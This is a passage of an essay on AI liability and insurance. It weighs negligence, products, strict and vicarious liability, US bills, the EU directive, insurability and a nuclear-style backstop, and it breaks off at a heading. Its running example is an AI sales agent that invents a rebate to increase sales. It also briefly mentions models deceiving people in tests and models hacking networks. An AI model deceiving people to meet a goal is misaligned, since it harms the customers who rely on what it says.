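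The evidence from the industry is mixed. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company thinking only about lawsuits would be unlikely to publish that. Lawsuits can also bring out information. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawsuits helped start some car recalls, and families suing OpenAI have already made detailed allegations about how it tested GPT-4o. But these families found out only after someone had died, which would be much too late for a harm that might kill a million people.

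### Gambling when ruin is likely

His other objection is that a developer that has already caused a disaster may take on risky projects while it waits for the court to rule. If the damages will bankrupt it anyway, it has little left to lose, and a risky project might earn enough to save it. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection".

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion has caused $30 billion of harm. It could rush out a new model that has a 20% chance of earning $40 billion and an 80% chance of causing another $30 billion of harm. On average, society would lose $16 billion. If the developer does nothing, its shareholders get nothing. If it gambles and wins, they keep $30 billion after paying for the first disaster, so the gamble is worth $6 billion to them on average. A developer with the same $20 billion and no damages to pay would refuse, because it would have a 20% chance of ending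 up with $60 billion and an 80% chance of ending up with nothing. That is worth $12 billion on average, less than it already has.

Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster to build superhuman AI. He adds that the hope of a government rescue might not prevent this, because executives could expect to lose their own money and status if the company failed. A negligence rule would somewhat reduce the temptation to race, since the developer might still win the first case and would not want to look reckless to the jury.

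This objection is a serious problem for Weil's proposal too. A $50 billion award for a modest accident would put a developer worth $20 billion in the same position before any catastrophe had happened. Someone would need the power to stop the developer from releasing new models during the case, and damages alone don't provide that power.

### Ramakrishnan's remedies and his change of mind

Ramakrishnan suggests several new laws that might help. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate risks of that kind. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors and officers would be personally liable if it had hired no such outsiders. They might also be liable if the developer had skipped a safety precaution that a comparable rival was using and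 that could plausibly have prevented the disaster.

Extra damages would do little to a company already bankrupt, so they would mainly help with smaller harms. Making directors personally liable looks more promising. Directors could never pay for a $500 billion disaster, but the risk of losing their own savings might make them careful even if the risk of losing the company would not.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any such changes would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks before any harm occurs, and to give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do. This partly answers Weil's complaint that regulators don't know how to make AI safe, because a government can order a developer to look for dangers without knowing what the developer will find.

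In September 2024 he had written a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued that detailed regulation might be premature, because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought that people still understood little about AI safety, but that the dangerous capabilities were arriving.

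The change is smaller than the headline suggests. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied to an article that Ramakrishnan wrote with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung. That article described tort law, which includes negligence and products liability, as mostly a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Ramakrishnan seems to have changed his mind mainly about how soon the regulation is needed. Weil has changed his view less. Harvard College's announcement of his talk in February 2026 still described liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

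Both men want liability and some rules, but they disagree about which to rely on more. Weil's approach could do a lot to make developers careful if catastrophes usually come after many smaller accidents and legislatures allow very large punitive damages, but it can do very little if the first serious accident might be the catastrophe.

### When to rely on liability

Shavell's model leads to a rule that requires estimating what share of the harm the developer should expect to pay for, allowing for the chances that it goes bankrupt or is never sued.

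Liability is enough when the developer understands the risk, would almost certainly face a lawsuit and could pay for all the harm. The earlier example of $8 million a year in forged invoices would meet these conditions if the businesses could trace their losses.

When a developer would pay for a substantial part of the harm it causes, liability needs to be combined with rules. For example, a developer worth $20 billion that might cause $30 billion of harm, with a 75% chance of being sued, would expect to pay for half. The rules set a minimum level of care, and the threat of damages gives the more dangerous developers a reason to exceed it. Shavell found that the government can then set the minimum lower than if it relied on rules alone, which saves the safer firms some money.

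Liability does little to make a developer careful when the developer expects to pay for only a tiny part of the harm. If the harm is $500 billion and the developer has $20 billion in assets and a 50% chance of escaping suit, it can expect to pay for 2%. Shavell doesn't give a percentage at which liability stops being useful, but his model suggests a way to find it. If the threat of damages wouldn't persuade any developer to do more than a sensible rule requires, liability prevents no harm beyond what the rule already prevents, though victims might still collect something from a lawsuit.

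Frequent warning accidents could move a risk out of this last group, but only once the law allows damages for near misses. Until then, governments should plan without counting on those damages. They should also require developers to investigate and report serious risks, even where liability works fairly well. The main reason to trust liability is that developers know the most about their models, and that reason no longer holds if they avoid learning about the risks.

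## Choosing a liability rule and dividing it among developer, deployer and user

A liability rule determines what a victim must prove and which companies she can sue. American courts could apply at least four rules to AI, and the choice could determine whether a victim recovers everything or nothing.

Suppose a retailer sells home heating online through an AI sales agent, which a software firm built on a developer's model. The retailer has told the agent to increase sales. The agent assures a woman that a $15,000 heat pump comes with a $6,000 government rebate. No such rebate exists, so she pays $6,000 more than she expected. No one at the three companies told the agent to lie. The agent also tells a man that a gas heater is safe in a room without ventilation, and the fumes put him in hospital.

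### Negligence and financial loss

To win in negligence, a victim has to show that a company had a duty to take care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the loss. Any careless company can be liable, whether it trained the model, tested it or deployed it. The man in hospital has a good claim, because companies have a general duty not to injure people carelessly. He could sue the developer if it skipped tests that would have shown that the agent often made up facts, and the retailer if it never checked what the agent told customers about safety.

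The woman would probably lose against the developer. Courts rarely recognise a duty to protect strangers from financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or property damage. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case in which accountants carelessly audited a company and a lender who trusted the audit lost money. The court refused to make the accountants pay. Judges have worried that such claims would have no clear limit, because one careless statement can cost thousands of strangers money.

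Ramakrishnan also imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts talking about the market. The trader would owe nothing to someone who lost money by following the parrot's advice. Under current doctrine, a developer whose agent defrauds a stranger is in the same position, although most people would see a large difference between the two cases.

The woman has a better claim against the retailer. The rule has exceptions for special relationships, such as when a company invites someone to rely on what it tells them, and the retailer invited her to rely on the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. American victims may find it harder to win compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that contract or agency law would hold a business to an offer its customer-service model made because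 of a malfunction.

Negligence has a similar gap for emotional harm. If a chatbot talks to a child in a sexualised way and causes severe distress, the child usually has no claim, because courts allow claims for distress alone in only a few situations, such as seeing a close relative killed. Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes".

He wants courts to fill them with a narrow new duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts (deliberate wrongs such as fraud) if a person did them. He thinks a general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, because it might make a developer liable for harms such as the grief some users felt when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model.

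Ramakrishnan's best precedent is a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let outsiders defrauded by an investment bank's employee sue the bank for supervising him carelessly. He thinks developers are even more closely connected to an agent's fraud, because they made the agent, while the bank only hired the employee. But the court stressed that the bank knew or should have known about this employee's past behaviour. A developer may know only that models sometimes deceive people in tests, and a judge might want a more specific warning.

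### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

Even if a court accepts that the developer had a duty to the woman, she still has to prove that the developer was careless. She might have to pay experts to go through its testing records, which would cost far more than the $6,000 she lost.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would spare the plaintiff this expense when an AI model has behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury could infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless, but it would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

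Courts already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that rarely happens without it. Ramakrishnan suggests that a model malfunctions if it does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or if it violates a clear expectation of safety. The invented rebate would probably meet the first condition, and the advice about the gas heater would meet the second. A medical chatbot that suggested a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would probably meet neither, so the patient would need other evidence of carelessness.

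The doctrine would give victims less reason to investigate, so lawsuits would reveal less about developers. Ramakrishnan accepts this drawback but thinks it is wrong to make a victim with a good case bear extra expense for everyone else's benefit. He also expects many victims to investigate anyway, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages.

The doctrine works less well when several companies shaped the agent's behaviour. The lie about the rebate may have come from the developer's training, the software firm's design or the retailer's instruction to increase sales. The malfunction suggests that somebody was careless but doesn't show who. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1944, when a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't tell which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court let him sue all of them and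 left them to explain what had happened. Judges could treat the companies the same way, which would give each one a reason to keep records of its tests and instructions.

The woman also has to show that the carelessness caused her loss, which Weil argues will often defeat victims. If the developer skipped some tests, she must show that those tests would have prevented this particular lie, and perhaps nobody understands the model well enough to know. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the carelessness is obvious. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain didn't turn back for a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could know whether a search would have saved him, but the appeal court still held the defendant liable for full damages. This approach helps victims of very careless developers more than those whose evidence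 of carelessness is also thin.

### Products liability and its gaps

Under products liability, the victim must show that the AI agent is a product, that a company sold or distributed it, and that a defect in it caused the harm. Under one test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, a test that Ramakrishnan notes is close to negligence. Under another, a design is defective if it is less safe than consumers expect, regardless of how careful the company was.

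Every company in the chain of distribution can be liable, which here would mean the developer and the software firm. The retailer would probably be outside the chain because it bought the agent for its own use. The man in hospital could sue the companies that made the agent, even though he never bought it. The woman probably couldn't, because the standard American rule covers only harm to people and property.

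The biggest gap in products liability is that it depends on a sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that if a developer uses an agent only to sell its own subscriptions, no one has distributed the agent, so products liability wouldn't apply to any injury it causes. Nor would it apply if a model escapes during internal testing, if a thief steals its weights, or if the developer lends it to an outside tester who misuses it. When a developer publishes weights for free, products liability might apply if it did so for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not otherwise.

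Courts could extend the rule to free releases, but everyone in the chain would then be liable, including people who can do little about the defect. A hobbyist who put a free model in an app might have to pay for a flaw in how the developer trained it. Negligence already covers all of these situations, because the victim only has to show that someone was careless.

Ramakrishnan also worries that the rule would point juries towards the wrong evidence. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. Those factors fit a complaint about the agent's written instructions, but not a complaint that the developer did too little testing or that its staff ignored warnings of misuse.

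Bystanders face a further problem, because the rule was developed to protect consumers. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeal court dismissed a claim because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, a hacking tool might work as its buyers expect and still be very dangerous to everyone else.

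Despite these problems, Ramakrishnan is open to adding products liability to negligence for the most flagrant malfunctions. This would make compensation more certain for some victims, but products liability can't replace negligence as long as it leaves out so many of the ways a model can cause harm.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Some activities, such as blasting with dynamite, remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Courts call these activities abnormally dangerous and hold the people who do them strictly liable. A victim only has to show that the activity qualifies and caused the harm.

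Neither of the retailer's customers would be likely to win under this rule. Businesses use AI sales agents widely, and under a leading summary of American law, an activity in common use can't be abnormally dangerous. The rule fits a model that can break into computer networks by itself better. Writing after the break-ins by OpenAI's models, Porcaro (2026) argues for applying it to advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. He observes that developers themselves describe their models as increasingly good at hacking and their safeguards as imperfect, which sounds much like a danger that reasonable care can't remove.

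Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and its user might be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. He also thinks the rule would spare judges and juries from working out from the latest research what reasonable care requires. But he concedes that courts have traditionally applied it to activities that threaten physical harm, so it might not cover stolen data or money.

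Weil's argument is about the decision to go ahead at all. He says that in a negligence case, the court looks for a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, no such precaution exists and the victim loses. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

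Ramakrishnan's answer works for reckless releases, but it doesn't cover a release that was reasonable and still hurt people. In the earlier example of a model that does $500 million of good and $100 million of harm, a developer that took every worthwhile precaution would owe nothing under negligence, and the victims would bear the $100 million loss. Strict liability would compensate them but might keep the model off the market. The choice depends on whether it is fair to leave those victims with the loss, as well as on incentives.

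Courts would find it hard to adopt Weil's and Porcaro's proposals under existing doctrine. American courts have generally refused to apply this kind of strict liability to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, as opposed to the people who use them. The argument for applying it will also get weaker as more developers build models with the same abilities and their use becomes common. A legislature could ignore both obstacles, but it would have to define which abilities count as abnormally dangerous.

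### The software industry's case for duties by role

The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, opposes both strict liability and products liability. BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation* argues that both rules judge companies by outcomes rather than conduct, even though the outcome depends heavily on how the deployer uses the system. BSA writes that if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers get sick, nobody should blame the egg supplier.

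BSA would instead give each company obligations that match its role and hold it liable if it does not meet them. A developer would assess the risks that arise in training a model, and a deployer would assess the risks that arise from its own use of the model. BSA points to a Colorado law that, as passed, put a duty of care on both and listed steps each could take to be presumed careful.

The egg comparison is fair when the deployer caused the problem. If the retailer told its agent never to lose a sale, that is much like undercooking the pies. But eggs can also arrive contaminated. If the model learned to invent facts during training, the retailer may have had no way to notice, and the blame belongs with the model's supplier. BSA also overstates how far products liability ignores conduct, since one of the main tests in products liability closely resembles negligence.

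A list of approved steps tells a small deployer exactly what to do, which a general duty of reasonable care doesn't. But a developer might complete every step while knowing about a danger that the list leaves out. A court could then let victims overcome the presumption of reasonable care with evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

### Answering for the agent's wrongs

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another commits on its behalf. If a human salesperson had invented the rebate to close the sale, the retailer would have to pay even if it had trained and supervised him well. Applied to AI, this rule suits the woman's case better than the other three rules. She would have to show that the agent did something that would be fraud if a person did it, and that it was doing the retailer's work at the time. The limits on claims for purely financial loss wouldn't stop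 her, because the law has always allowed such claims for fraud.

There is a good argument for treating deployers this way, because a retailer could otherwise reduce its liability for fraud by replacing its sales staff with software. The retailer also gains from each sale and chooses the agent's instructions, so it has both a reason and a way to prevent the agent from deceiving customers.

American courts don't yet treat software as an agent in this sense, and Ramakrishnan sees several problems with doing so. An employer is liable only for wrongs within the scope of the job. If someone sends an AI agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds an unrelated stranger on the way, the victim might get nothing. The rule also doesn't fit a developer that has given its model away, because the model no longer works on the developer's behalf. And it leaves out careless companies that were never the agent's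 employer, such as a testing firm that missed the agent's tendency to lie.

Carelessness by an AI agent is harder to deal with than fraud, because a court would have to decide what a reasonable AI system would have done. The court might compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors. But if most doctors already use the same model, their error rate will reflect the model's, and the model will always look reasonable.

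The answer could also depend on irrelevant technical details. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who tells a developer's chatbot that she is suicidal. A week later, she asks another of the developer's chatbots for the heights of nearby buildings. The second chatbot has no access to what she told the first, so it has arguably done nothing careless, and the developer might escape liability under this rule. Liability should depend on whether the developer could have passed the warning to the second chatbot.

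These objections mostly concern developers and accidents. They are much weaker against holding a deployer liable when an agent doing the deployer's business commits what looks like a deliberate wrong, such as fraud.

### Splitting the bill

More than one company will often be liable. Suppose 500 customers each lose $6,000 to the invented rebate, a total of $3 million, and a court finds the developer 60% responsible and the retailer 40%. If both can pay, the developer owes $1.8 million and the retailer $1.2 million.

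If the retailer has gone bankrupt, the amount the customers can collect depends on the rule for sharing liability, which differs between US states. Where each company owes only its own share, they can collect $1.8 million. Where the companies are jointly and severally liable, they can collect the whole $3 million from the developer.

Joint liability protects the customers and gives the developer a reason to choose its deployers carefully or require them to carry insurance. But it might also make the developer refuse to deal with small firms. Joint liability therefore seems most useful when the developer can easily check on its deployers, and least useful after it has published a model that anyone can download.

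Contracts can shift the cost again. The developer's terms might require the retailer to repay any damages the developer has to pay. This doesn't reduce what the customers can claim, since they never agreed to it, but it can undo the court's division of the damages. If a large developer can push the whole cost onto small deployers, it has less reason to fix its model.

Users should usually bear a loss only when they caused it deliberately or carelessly. A fraudster who tricks the agent into lying is the main wrongdoer, although a company that ignored obvious signs of the fraud might also be liable. In many places a court can reduce a victim's award if she was careless herself. A reduction could be fair if the order page said clearly that no rebate applied, but not if the agent had told her to ignore the notice.

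### American law in late 2026

The Trump administration has favoured liability over new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks thought existing liability laws would work better. But she found that some legal experts doubted those laws were strong enough, and that there were few precedents on who pays for harm by AI agents or how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was "unsettled" whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

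The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. A federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product, so products liability could apply. The ruling was preliminary, and no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones.

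The settlement left open whether AI is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general. A Missouri appeals court has held that the Lyft ride-hailing app is a product, while a California trial court held that social media platforms are not, though it let negligence claims against them go ahead.

California's AB 316, passed in 2025, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault. The law therefore stops the retailer and the developer from blaming the agent, but it doesn't give the woman a new claim for her $6,000.

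Members of Congress have proposed going further:

- The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers in federal law on principles borrowed from products liability. This would avoid waiting for each state's courts to decide whether AI is a product.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, both developers and operators would face civil and criminal liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* dates the senators' push to 30 September 2026 and gives their reason, which is to make companies work harder to stop such attacks.
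- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act on 7 October 2026. As Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it, the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that a leading Senate Democrat published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.

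The bill on hacking would not help the retailer's customers, but criminal penalties could matter when a company is too poor to pay damages, if they apply to its executives. The CLAIM Act comes closest to filling the gap that Ramakrishnan describes, because the woman is a third party with no contract with the developer. It would help her only if the final text covers purely financial losses. Any of these proposals that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

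### European law from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member countries have until that date to put it into national law. If a country is late, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company.

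The directive contains a rule close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. If an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect if the company refuses to obey an order to disclose evidence.

The man poisoned by the heater could use these rules against the companies that made the agent. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which American negligence law often leaves out. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the woman would have to rely on national contract, consumer or fraud law. It covers free and open-source software only if someone supplies the software commercially.

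In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault and causation in national lawsuits over AI. It would have covered kinds of loss that the product rules leave out. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so these claims still depend on each country's law.

### Choosing between the rules

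Negligence is the best general rule for AI because it covers internal testing, theft and free releases, and it can apply to every company in the supply chain. But it needs both of Ramakrishnan's additions. Without them, victims of fraud would have no claim against the developer, and victims of obvious malfunctions would spend too much proving carelessness. Deployers should be liable for fraud by their AI agents as they would be for fraud by their staff. The case for strict liability is strongest for rare and very dangerous abilities that a legislature can define clearly, when the developer could pay for the harm.

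| Rule | Who bears what | What speaks for it | Sign that it is misfiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Each careless company pays; victims bear harm that reasonable care wouldn't have prevented | Covers every stage from training to use, and leaves room for useful but risky models | Victims of clear wrongs lose because no company had a duty to them |
| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | The developer pays for flagrant failures unless the jury finds that it was careful | Victims don't need expensive experts to bring a good case | Developers pay to settle claims over reasonable mistakes, or for faults in a deployer's instructions |
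| Products liability | Companies that made or sold the system pay for defects | Victims can often win without examining the developer's conduct | Developers avoid liability by keeping risky systems in-house or giving them away |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Whoever carries out the activity pays, however careful it was | Victims don't bear the harm that remains after reasonable care | Developers withdraw useful models, or go bankrupt before they have paid |
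| Vicarious liability | The deployer, and perhaps the developer, pays for the agent's wrongs | A business can't escape liability for fraud by replacing staff with software | Cases depend on which model gave the answer, or on what a "reasonable" model would do |

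## Deciding what insurers can carry and what governments must back

The third test is whether insurers can carry the loss. A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster out of its own money might be able to insure against one. More victims would then be compensated, and the insurer would have a reason to examine the developer's precautions. If insurers can't carry the whole loss, a government has to decide whether to promise to cover the rest, and what to charge for that promise.

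### What makes a loss insurable

Insurers want four things from a risk. Losses should be mostly independent, so that one client's accident doesn't make another's more likely. The insurer needs a fair idea of how often losses happen and how big they are. Moral hazard, the tendency of insured clients to become more careless, should be small. The worst case has to be small enough for the insurer to survive.

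Independence between losses matters most for AI. Suppose 1,000 businesses use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million because its agent fails. If the failures are independent, an insurer covering all of them can expect ten losses a year, totaling $100 million. If it keeps $200 million ready, it can pay for 20 losses, and the chance of more than 20 in one year is only about 0.15%. If investors want an 8% annual return on that $200 million, premiums must cover $16 million a year on top of the expected losses. Each client would then pay about $116,000 a year, plus a share of the insurer's running costs.

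Now suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and the only danger is a flaw in that model. Each year the flaw has a 1% chance of appearing, and if it does, every client loses $10 million at once. Each client faces the same risk as before, and the average loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer now owes nothing in most years and $10 billion in about one year out of 100. With $200 million, it could pay its clients only two cents on the dollar. Keeping $10 billion ready would cost $800 million a year on top of the average loss, so each client would have to pay about $900,000 a year to insure against an average loss of $100,000.

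More clients would help in the first case, because good and bad luck even out. In the second case, 10,000 clients would mean a loss of $100 billion. Insurers normally deal with large disasters by buying cover from reinsurers, who balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, but a flaw in a popular AI model could hit both places on the same day.

Real AI losses fall between these two extremes. If a retailer gives its AI sales agent bad instructions, the mistake will probably hurt only that retailer's customers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon worries more about a single mistake by an AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him and compares such losses to those from terrorism and pandemics.

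AI losses are also hard to measure. CSIS lists a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, a deepfake fraud that cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. An average of such figures would be almost useless for setting a premium. Cristian Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurer of AI agents, thinks people make too much of missing data. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he points out that every new risk lacks a history, and that insurers can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it, which they could never do with a nuclear plant. He is more concerned that the technology changes too quickly for last year's losses to predict next year's.

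Insurers can manage moral hazard if they can monitor their clients, but at present they mostly can't. A 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market found that insurers often don't know whether a client uses AI at all. This also makes it hard for an insurer to limit its worst-case loss. It can cap each policy at $10 million, but if it doesn't know how many clients depend on the same model, it doesn't know how many policies it might have to pay out at once.

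In October 2025, the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied a standard list of nine insurability criteria to generative AI. AI clearly failed three and passed only one. CSIS gives two inconsistent accounts of which three it failed, but both include the maximum loss and the insurer's lack of information. A government could help insurers get more information by requiring companies to report incidents. The maximum loss is harder to limit because it comes from many companies choosing the same few models.

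### What companies could buy in 2026

Most businesses that had cover for AI in 2026 had it by accident, because their policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports an AIUC finding that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent. This exposure was mainly in policies for cyberattacks, general liability, technology errors and claims against directors.

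Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies became available in January 2026, and more than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions that year. By April, US state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company might lose cover because the person suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

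Filing an exclusion doesn't commit an insurer to using it, and AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about uninsurable AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They noted that ordinary policies were already paying some AI claims, and they expected a separate market for AI insurance to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. The cyberattack market took about 20 years to develop, however.

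A few specialists already sell AI insurance. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. Either limit would cover the $8 million a year in forged invoices from the earlier example, but not a catastrophe.

Frontier developers can buy more insurance, but still far less than they might need. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025. A year later, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*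 that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its copyright settlement.

Developers also protect themselves by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, and its competitors have similar terms, with an exception for copyright and other intellectual property claims. A deployer that pays $50,000 a year for a model could recover at most $50,000 from the developer after a $10 million loss. If the deployer's own insurer has excluded AI, the deployer must bear the rest or go bankrupt and leave its customers unpaid.

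*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan by 37 authors from AIUC, other insurers, AI companies and research groups, is more hopeful. They believe insurers could offer AI cover in the billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry shares incident data and agrees on standards. But they expect catastrophes to require other arrangements, including government backstops.

### When insurers make companies safer

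An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect clients, charge careful ones less and refuse the worst. But an insured client has less to lose from an accident. Whether insurance reduces harm therefore depends on which effect is larger.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) compares the two effects with what a company would have done uninsured. Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition leads it to spend only $40 million. Being insured makes it less careful, so it would spend only $25 million if the insurer set no conditions. Insurance improves safety if the insurer's conditions raise that spending to $70 million, but reduces it if they raise spending only to $30 million. The more careless a company would be without insurance, the more room an insurer has to improve its safety.

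Trout thinks frontier developers leave a lot of room for insurers to improve safety. Developers are racing for a huge market, and competitors get much of the benefit of any safety research they publish. All of them would suffer if one caused the AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, but each would rather let the others pay to prevent it. An insurer covering several developers avoids some of these problems. It gains from safety research whichever client uses it, much as the insurer of a whole street gains more from one fireproof house than the owner does.

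He expects the biggest improvement for catastrophes that hurt bystanders, because bystanders can't take their business elsewhere. Young companies also tend to neglect rare disasters, but an insurer that knowingly covers such a disaster can't, because it would have to pay the claims. Early nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government study at the time estimated 1 in 20,000.

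Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy, drew a much gloomier conclusion from the history of cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary, they found that insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, and set shallow security requirements that they enforced poorly. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks. Cyber insurance became profitable but didn't make clients much more secure.

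Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently improved. Many now scan clients' systems continuously and require basic protections such as a second login step. But he concedes that an insurer may find it cheaper to reduce lawsuits than accidents. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could have been used as evidence of negligence. He thinks disclosure laws and strict liability would remove much of the benefit of hiding problems.

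Schwarcz and Wolff have the better evidence about what an ordinary insurance market would do for AI, since cyber insurance is the most similar existing product and the same companies would sell both. Trout's verdict is also conditional. He wants governments to require a few large developers to carry catastrophe cover, preferably from a mutual, a single specialist insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the subsidiary could hardly refuse its parent anything. Nuclear power has both a mutual and an insurers' pool, and its safety has improved greatly, but it also has a strict government regulator, so the improvement can't all be credited to insurers.

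### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the main model for insuring AI catastrophes. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst nuclear accidents, and companies wouldn't build reactors without that cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the coverage amounts as of July 2025.

When a nuclear accident harms the public, the operator's own insurance pays first. Operators must carry $500 million of private cover for each site, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. A pool of American insurers provides this cover, and ordinary home and business policies exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers know where they are exposed.

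If damage exceeds $500 million, every operator in the country must contribute, including those that did nothing wrong. The limit is about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or roughly $15 billion in total. After a $2 billion accident, for example, insurers would pay $500 million and operators would owe about $15.8 million per reactor. Operators pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident, so they don't need to keep $15 billion in a fund.

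If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, it can add a surcharge of up to 5%, which is about $7.9 million per reactor or $750 million overall. This brings the cap on the operators' liability to a little over $16 billion. If damage exceeds the cap, Congress has committed to deciding whether victims need more help. The law doesn't guarantee any particular sum, although people often describe the government as the scheme's third layer.

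The scheme's only serious test so far was the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Claims and legal costs eventually came to about $71 million, well within the first layer, and the industry-wide layer has never been used.

Some of the nuclear scheme would be hard to copy for AI. CSIS points out that reactors are few, stay in one place and answer to one regulator, while companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. There are also far fewer frontier developers than reactors to share the bill. If five developers had to provide $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion. They might owe it just after a disaster had led governments to suspend all their models, when they could least afford to pay.

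### Trout's nuclear model for AI

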